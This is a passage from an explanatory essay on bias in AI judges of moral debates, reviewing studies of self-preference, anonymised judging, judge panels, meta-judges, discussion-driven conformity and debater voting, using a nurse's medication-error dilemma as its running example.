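The measured bias also depends on the comparison researchers use. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction to this experiment, replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's, Llama-4-Scout's self-preference was only 6 to 8 percentage points. The estimates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were below zero.

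A judge can also easily guess which answer to a reading-comprehension question is its own by answering the question again and seeing which one matches. This doesn't work in a moral debate where developers assign the positions. Model X may have had to argue against its own opinion, so a judge built on X can't identify X's argument from its conclusion, though it can still favour the conclusion it agrees with.

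### Asking narrower questions

Developers can also try to reduce a judge's bias by changing what they ask it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first measured self-preference with the models' names hidden. Twenty models each responded to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response from 0 to 10, and two responses counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own responses with equal ones from other models. Each pair was labelled only A and B and shown in both orders.

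Let *ρ* be the share of these pairs in which the model chose its own response both times. Let *ρ*<sub>null</sub> be the share of similar pairs, both written by other models, in which it chose a response designated in advance both times. Self-preference is then

*β* = *ρ* − *ρ*<sub>null</sub>

LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased model, chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, so its *β* was 0.307. Eight models favoured their own responses and nine favoured other models' responses, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring lowest at −0.229. Hiding the names therefore didn't make these judges neutral. However, the scores depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which responses were equal, so a judge with different standards could appear biased for or against itself.

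To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge compare the two responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of making a single choice between A and B. The response that won more of these comparisons won overall. They expected a familiar style to influence five specific comparisons less than one general impression.

This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average across four models with high self-preference. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was about 19% at most. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing was less effective and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

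The paper describes the original method inconsistently, in one place as a choice between A and B and in another as separate scores for each response. If the judges originally scored each response separately, some of the reduction may come from switching to a direct comparison rather than from hiding information.

It is also unclear how much the method reduces the judges' accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at identifying the better response, but they give no figures. They tested this on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, so the judges could have become worse at closer cases without the test detecting it. The method also uses more computation.

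They did not test moral debates. These five questions would be less useful there because none of them is about which moral consideration matters more. A judge's moral leaning could also influence several of the five answers, because the judge may rate the side it agrees with as more accurate and logical.

### Anonymous advocates

In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) built anonymity into a system for choosing the better of two answers to a user's question. Models called advocates argue for each answer. A judge scores their arguments from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including accuracy and reasoning, and gives feedback. Jurors with personas, such as a retired professor of ethics, then vote on the winner, and the judge's scores break ties.

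The system hides the source of each advocate's argument from the judge and the jurors. The prompts also limit arguments to between 80 and 150 words, depending on the stage. But the jurors see the judge's scores and comments before they vote, so a juror could follow the judge instead of assessing the arguments independently. Hiding the advocates' identities doesn't prevent this.

Anonymity hid little in the main tests, because GPT-4-Turbo played every advocate, judge and juror. The two answers under discussion came from different models, sometimes including GPT-4-Turbo, so self-preference could still have affected which answer won. The published prompts label them "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" and do not name the models that wrote them, but GPT-4-Turbo might have recognised its own style.

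Harrasse and colleagues say that anonymity and the variety of roles reduce the judge's preferences for arguments in a certain position and for longer ones, but they didn't test anonymity separately. Their experiments varied the number of jurors and whether the jurors had personas, which improved agreement with human preferences. Removing names is also unlikely to reduce either bias, since the judge can still see which argument comes first and which is longer. They defined a measure of how often an evaluator wrongly prefers its own model family, but they report no results for it.

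A separate test would require no new debates. Researchers could give the judge the same transcripts with and without the names and compare the verdicts. The test would be informative only if the advocates used different models and one used the same model as the judge.

### Karpathy's LLM Council

A system can also hide which model wrote each answer at one stage and reveal it at the next. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published LLM Council, a program he wrote over a weekend. Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes his description, in which several models answer a question and rank one another's work, and then a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing* lists the council members as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 as the chairman.

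When the models rank the answers, they see them labelled "Response A", "Response B" and so on. In the chairman's prompt, however, the program labels each answer and each ranking with the name of the model that wrote it. As chairman, Gemini therefore reads its own answer under its own name before it writes the conclusion, and it also sees how each of the other models ranked the answers.

LLM Council is therefore blind only during the ranking. The prompt instructs the chairman to consider the rankings but does not require it to follow them. The program calculates each answer's average rank but doesn't give this to the chairman. If Gemini, as chairman, overrated its own answer, it could base the final response on that answer even if every other model had ranked it last.

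Developers could remove the names from the chairman's prompt, though Gemini might still recognise its own writing. A chairman from outside the council would avoid that problem. With either change, a chairman that favours reporting the error could still give more space to answers that recommend it.

The ranking stage has a weakness too. The program assigns the letters without shuffling the answers, so every model reads them in the same order. If the models generally preferred the first answer, its author would have an advantage in all four rankings.

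Karpathy reported that the models often ranked another model's answer above their own. This doesn't rule out self-preference. If all four answers were equally good, an unbiased model would put another model's answer first 75% of the time, so a model that did so only 60% of the time would still be favouring itself.

When Karpathy used the program to discuss chapters of a book, the models consistently praised GPT-5.1's answers the most and ranked Claude's the lowest. He found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred Gemini's more condensed answers. This is one person's impression, and the models' ranking may have been justified. But if they preferred GPT-5.1 for its length, anonymity could not have helped, because the length of each answer was still visible. Limiting every answer to the same number of words would have been a simple way to test this.

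## What do several judges achieve that one does not?

Hiding names from a judge doesn't remove its moral leanings, so developers often add more judges in the hope that different leanings will cancel out. The judges can read the transcript separately and vote. They can instead discuss the case, reading each other's verdicts before giving their final ones. Or they can pass their verdicts to another model, called a meta-judge, which weighs them and states the result. Some systems mix these designs. In Harrasse and colleagues' system, for example, jurors vote separately after seeing a judge's scores.

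*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for panels. On six datasets, none of them about moral debates, a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also showed less bias toward its members' own models, as one would expect from a vote. If one of three judges favours the debater that shares its base model, the other two can outvote it. But most of the judges may share a moral leaning, and then voting would not remove it.

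### What voting does to a shared leaning

Suppose a judge rules in 70% of debates about the nurse that she should report the error, and three such judges vote independently. If *p* is each judge's probability of ruling for reporting, the majority does so with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that all three judges rule for reporting, and the second is the probability that exactly two do. With *p* = 0.7, the terms are 0.343 and 0.441, so the panel rules for reporting in 78% of debates. That figure rises to 84% with five judges and 90% with nine.

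According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not. A panel of independent judges would benefit in this way if each had a 0.7 chance of being right. In a moral debate, however, 0.7 may only measure how often a judge favors one side. Voting then makes the panel favor that side even more often, and its more consistent verdicts may look more trustworthy than a single judge's.

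Judges with opposing leanings can offset one another. If three judges rule for reporting with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the majority does so in 50% of debates. But this only works because someone chose a judge with a leaning of 0.3 to balance the one with 0.7. If the third judge also had a leaning of 0.7, the majority would rule for reporting in 70% of debates. The same three judges might all lean the same way on a different dilemma.

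One clear advantage of a balanced panel is that the debate can more easily decide the outcome. Suppose the case against reporting is unusually good and lowers every judge's probability of ruling for reporting by 0.1. The balanced panel then rules for reporting in only 34% of debates, while the panel of three judges who each started at 0.7 still does so in 65%.

Developers can also have one judge vote repeatedly. In their debates about science-fiction stories, Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of several verdicts from the same GPT-4-Turbo judge raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points. When a single adviser argued for one answer, repeated voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Repeated voting moves the result for each question toward the judge's more common answer, so it helps only if that answer is usually right. In the nurse's case, it would make the verdict more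 stable, but the verdict would still depend just as much on one judge.

### How many independent judges are there?

These calculations assume that the judges vote independently, but models often make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose each of *n* votes has variance *v* and each pair of votes has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

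*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five judges with an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges soon adds little, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the average correlation. In this example, the limit is 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges answered three sets of 1,000 questions about language, such as whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. On the first set, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was correct on 72% of the questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about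 94%.

Unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Nine independent judges of this quality would almost never make a unanimous mistake. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other datasets, where nearly all the models were right or nearly all were wrong on most questions. Adding judges to the panel therefore left the majority's error rate about the same.

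Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as the panel on the first set of questions and better on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three gained only 0.06 points over the best individual judge, which was 89.55% accurate. But researchers need an answer key to find out which judge is best. Nobody can identify the best judge of a moral debate in advance, so it is more relevant to compare the panel with a judge picked at random. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, so a random pick would be expected to score 4.5 points lower than the panel.

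Choosing different judges may help more than adding similar ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, expanded the panel to 32 judges on the same three tasks and found that it was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They then replaced at most two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, which raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of their diversity by 25% to 56%. The replacements ranked 15th or lower when judging alone, while the judges they replaced had ranked in the top six but mostly duplicated one another.

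On moral questions, researchers can't measure how often two judges make the same mistake, so the verdict each judge gives before the debate is a better guide. If five judges from five companies all favour reporting beforehand, the panel offers little protection against that leaning.

Giving some judges more votes than others doesn't necessarily correct a leaning that the judges share. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal votes are the best rule for independent judges who are equally accurate. If their accuracies differ and there are two possible answers, a judge that is right with probability *x* should have the weight ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). A judge with 90% accuracy then has a weight of 2.2 and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.4, so one judge of the first kind can outvote five of the second. The paper also shows how to estimate weights without an answer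 key, from how the judges' answers relate to one another, but this still assumes that a correct answer exists. In a moral debate, such a method could give a judge more weight simply for sharing the panel's leaning.

### Discussing judges and meta-judges

Judges who vote separately can't correct one another's mistakes. Discussion gives them a chance to do so, but it also lets one judge's bias influence the rest. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared discussion with meta-judging to see which made bias worse. The judges scored two responses to the same prompt without knowing which models had written them, and the response with the higher score won. The responses came from MT-Bench and from CALM-Alignment, a collection of response pairs labelled with human preferences. The study did not cover moral debates.

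In the discussion design, a judge gives its scores and reasons, and a critic comments on them and gives its own assessment. The critic's prompt encourages it to disagree. The judge can then revise its scores, and its scores after three rounds decide the result. In the meta-judge design, two to four judges score the responses separately. The meta-judge then either selects one of their judgments or writes its own after reading them.

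The researchers measured four biases. For each one, they changed one feature of the task and counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

- Position bias: they reversed the order of the responses.
- Verbosity bias: they lengthened one response without meaning to improve it.
- Bandwagon bias: they added a statement that most people preferred one of the responses.
- Chain-of-thought bias: they had the judge reason through the task itself before assessing the responses.

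The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same on MT-Bench, averaged over GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. In the discussions shown here, the critic used the same model as the judge. The meta-judges read judgments from four models.

| Bias | One judge | Discussion, three rounds | Meta-judge selects | Meta-judge writes its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 80.9% | 69.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
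| Verbosity | 72.7% | 65.3% | 72.2% | 74.6% |
| Bandwagon | 75.9% | 72.8% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| Chain of thought | 84.6% | 73.2% | 80.6% | 84.0% |

Discussion made the verdicts less consistent for all four biases, with the largest drops for position and chain-of-thought bias. Nearly all of the decline came in the first round, when consistency fell for every bias, on both datasets and in all nine pairings of judge and critic. Later rounds did little to restore consistency.

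The meta-judges resisted the biases better. Compared with a single judge, they were slightly less sensitive to position but slightly more sensitive to the claim about what most people preferred. Writing a new judgment usually worked at least as well as selecting an existing one. Meta-judges that read only two judgments were less consistent than a single judge, and larger pools improved on a single judge only for position bias.

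Some of the drop seen when judges discuss a case may not be due to bias. The measure counts every changed verdict, including those that would have changed without any edit, and a discussion has more steps at which chance can affect the result. A critic instructed to disagree probably also makes verdicts less stable. Repeating each discussion without edits would show how much of the drop was random. In the chain-of-thought test, a judge that works through the task first may also change its verdict for a good reason.

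The choice of critic also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues altered a critic's internal workings so that the order of the responses couldn't affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 83% of the time on MT-Bench, compared with 79% when judging alone and 65% with a copy of itself as critic. Adding the same unbiased model to a meta-judge's pool had little effect. Discussion can therefore spread good judgment as well as bias, but nobody knows how to build a critic with no moral leanings.

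A meta-judge also brings back the problem that the panel was meant to solve, because one model's bias can again decide the verdict. If two of three judges rule against reporting in the nurse's debate, a meta-judge that favours reporting can still select the third judge's verdict. Researchers therefore need to test a meta-judge as they would any other judge.

### When does discussion improve the verdict?

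Judges can be consistent without being accurate, and studies have reached different conclusions about whether discussion makes them more accurate. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), judges shared their reasoning and revised their answers over several rounds, until a statistical test showed that the answers had stabilised. On several benchmarks, judges who discussed their answers this way were more accurate than a majority vote. The paper also gives a mathematical argument that discussion amplifies correct answers.

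Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, found the opposite for subjective scoring. Their judges rated 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5 on criteria such as organisation and coherence. In the main discussion design, one judge was told to be strict and the other to be lenient. They read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores over four rounds. The result was the average of their final scores.

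The table compares this design with several alternatives, with results averaged over six judge models. Error is measured as root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the human scores.

| Method | Error, essays | Average score, essays | Error, summaries | Average score, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.64 | 3.35 | 0.68 | 3.94 |
| Strict and lenient judges discuss | 0.94 | 2.90 | 0.81 | 3.83 |
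| Two neutral judges discuss | 0.73 | 3.25 | 0.69 | 3.96 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.97 | 2.73 | 0.88 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.58 | 3.57 | 0.50 | 4.23 |
| People | – | 3.49 | – | 4.29 |

The strict judge pulled the discussion toward its own scores. When the strict and lenient judges scored the essays alone, the midpoint between their scores was 3.15, but their discussion ended at an average of 2.90. When two neutral judges discussed the essays and summaries, the results were much closer to a single judge's. Most of the remaining difference on the essays came from one model, Gemma 3 12B. Song and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the unequal roles more than to the discussion.

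They also tested whether the judges were simply moving toward each other's scores. When the judges could read each other's reasons but not the scores, they disagreed more, and their errors grew to 1.04 on the essays and 0.99 on the summaries. Seeing the scores had apparently helped them coordinate.

A single judge with no assigned role came closest to how people ranked the essays and summaries. The lenient judge had smaller errors but a less accurate ranking. Its errors may have been smaller because the human scores were fairly high, so a judge that gave high scores to almost everything would have been close to them.

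The two studies may conflict partly because their tasks differ. When a question has an answer key, a judge can point to a mistake in another judge's calculation, and the rest can check it. With an essay, a strict judge can always name another weakness, and a lenient judge can't prove that it deserves only a half-point deduction. The judges may then agree because one of them gave in, not because they found a better answer.

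Other studies don't fit this explanation well. *SLMJury* used questions with definite answers, yet every discussion it tested was 0.69% to 3.29% less accurate than its strongest member was alone. According to the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), an early system called ChatEval evaluated open-ended answers through discussion, and its scores correlated 10% to 16% better with human judgments than a single judge's did. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, discussion among Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude did about as well as a majority vote.

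The studies also compared discussion with different baselines. Hu, Tan and colleagues used voting, while *SLMJury* used the strongest judge on the panel. Discussion could beat voting and still lose to the strongest judge. The type of task probably matters, but so do the judges' roles and the choice of baseline.

Moral debates contain both kinds of question. Discussion could plausibly help if one judge misreads the nurse's case and concludes that the wrong dose harmed the patient, because another can point to the sentence that shows it didn't. Discussion is less likely to settle whether the patient's right to know outweighs the danger of hidden mistakes, since neither judge can check the other's answer. Developers who assign one judge to defend duties and another to weigh consequences should also check whether one role usually wins, as the strict role did.

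### From a slight leaning to a consensus

Discussion can also turn a slight leaning into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, explains this with equations that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. Let *m* be the panel's average position, from −1 if every judge opposes reporting to +1 if every judge favours it. In a simplified form of the model, the position in the next round is

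*m*<sub>t+1</sub> = tanh[(*c* *m*<sub>t</sub> + *h*)/*T*]

Here *h* is each judge's own leaning, and *c* is the influence of the other judges, which grows with the number of verdicts each judge reads. *T* is the randomness in the judges' answers, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When *c*/*T* is greater than 1, even a small leaning can grow into a consensus.

For example, let *h* = 0.05 and *T* = 1, and suppose the panel starts evenly split. If *c* = 2, the average position moves to 0.05, 0.15, 0.33, 0.62, 0.86 and 0.94 over six rounds, by which point the expected share of judges favouring reporting is 97%. With the same leaning but *c* = 0.5, the position settles at about 0.10, with 55% in favour. In panels of three to ten judges, the model predicts a gradual rather than sudden change around the threshold.

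Okawa had six copies of GPT-3.5 judge pairs of responses, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. At a low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, the judges' initial preference for GPT-3.5's responses became a consensus within one or two rounds, and their agreement with human judgments fell. At higher temperatures, the judges were less likely to settle on their initial bias.

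Mixing models also reduced the effect of bias. In another experiment, groups of three copies of one model ended with average positions from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on how strongly the researcher had biased them toward one option. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 ranged only from −0.5 to 0.2.

In the experiments that tested the equations, the models chose between two symbols or assigned tasks to a man or a woman. They saw one another's choices but not the reasons, so they had little information besides what the majority chose. Judges who read full arguments about the nurse might conform less. It still makes sense to record every judge's verdict before discussion, and to have each judge read only some of the other verdicts, which would reduce the pull toward agreement.

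### Letting the debaters vote

Developers can replace judges with a vote among the debaters, as Zohny did with ADEPT's secret ballot, so that no arbiter model can override the panel. On questions with answer keys, voting seems to lose little accuracy. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared majority votes with judge models in four debate and collaboration systems, using tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Averaged over the four systems, a majority vote was correct 56.3% of the time and a judge model 55.8%.

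Both methods can fail when the debaters share an error. Yang, Li and colleagues describe a "confabulation consensus", in which several models repeat the same unsupported reasoning and outvote the one that is right. Their alternative, AgentAuditor, arranges the models' reasoning in a tree that branches wherever they disagree. An auditor model compares the branches at each split instead of counting the models on each side. AgentAuditor was correct 59.5% of the time on average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it found the right answer in 65% of the cases where only a minority of the models had it.

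Such a tree could also make a moral debate easier to follow by showing where the debaters in the nurse's case start to disagree. But AgentAuditor chooses between branches by checking facts, logic and assumptions, and both sides could pass those checks. The auditor's choice would then depend on its own moral view, as any other judge's would.

Voting by debaters also gives more influence to models that rarely change their positions, such as GPT-4.1 in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates. Okawa found that models differ in how readily they conform to one another. In a task about gender stereotypes, DeepSeek conformed the most, and the GPT models showed no tendency to conform.

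A difference in stubbornness can reverse a vote. Suppose three debaters favour reporting the error and two oppose it. The two opponents never change their minds, while each of the other three has a 40% chance of switching after a round of debate. If they switch independently, all three hold their position only 22% of the time (0.6³). In the other 78% of debates, at least one switches and the majority ends up against reporting, even if the opponents' arguments were no better.

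A secret ballot doesn't prevent this, because the debaters have already read one another's arguments before they vote. Also holding a ballot before the debate would at least show who switched. If nearly all the changes came from one base model, the result would reflect that model more than the arguments. Developers could also use the same base model for every debater. The debaters would then be about equally stubborn, but more likely to lean the same way.

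### Reporting the split

A system with several judges can show how they split instead of returning a single verdict. For example, it can state that three judges favoured reporting the error and two opposed it, and name the model behind each verdict. *From Debate to Deliberation* similarly lists the quality scores from its three judges separately. For unstructured debate, Gemini gave an average of 7.0 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave 8.1, a difference that the overall average of 7.5 would have hidden on its own.

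A split among models may not reflect a split among people. Li and colleagues compared the 32 judges' answers with those of people who had answered the same language questions. They measured the panel's error, *E*, as the average squared difference between the share of judges and the share of people who chose each answer. If one person drawn at random has an expected error of *J*, and *m* people have an expected error of *J*/*m*, then a panel with error *E* is equivalent to *J*/*E* people. The 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar judges would not raise this above 4.

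A three-to-two split on the nurse's case therefore shows only that these five judges disagreed. It doesn't mean that 60% of people would favour reporting, or that reporting has a 60% chance of being right. The split is still useful to a hospital, because it means that a different choice of judge could have produced the opposite verdict.

The split is more useful if it includes each judge's prior verdict and main reason. The following panel is invented.

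| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Main reason afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Report | Report | The patient has a right to know |
| B | Report | Report | The patient has a right to know |
| C | Do not report | Report | Her doctors may need to know about the dose later |
| D | Do not report | Do not report | Staff who fear punishment hide their mistakes |
| E | Report | Do not report | The duty to tell her belongs to the hospital |

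The panel favours reporting by three to two both before and after the debate, but these totals don't show that two judges changed their verdicts in opposite directions. If they do so again when the researchers repeat the test, the arguments about her future care and the hospital's own duty probably caused the changes. The hospital can then consider those two arguments for itself, whichever side has the majority.
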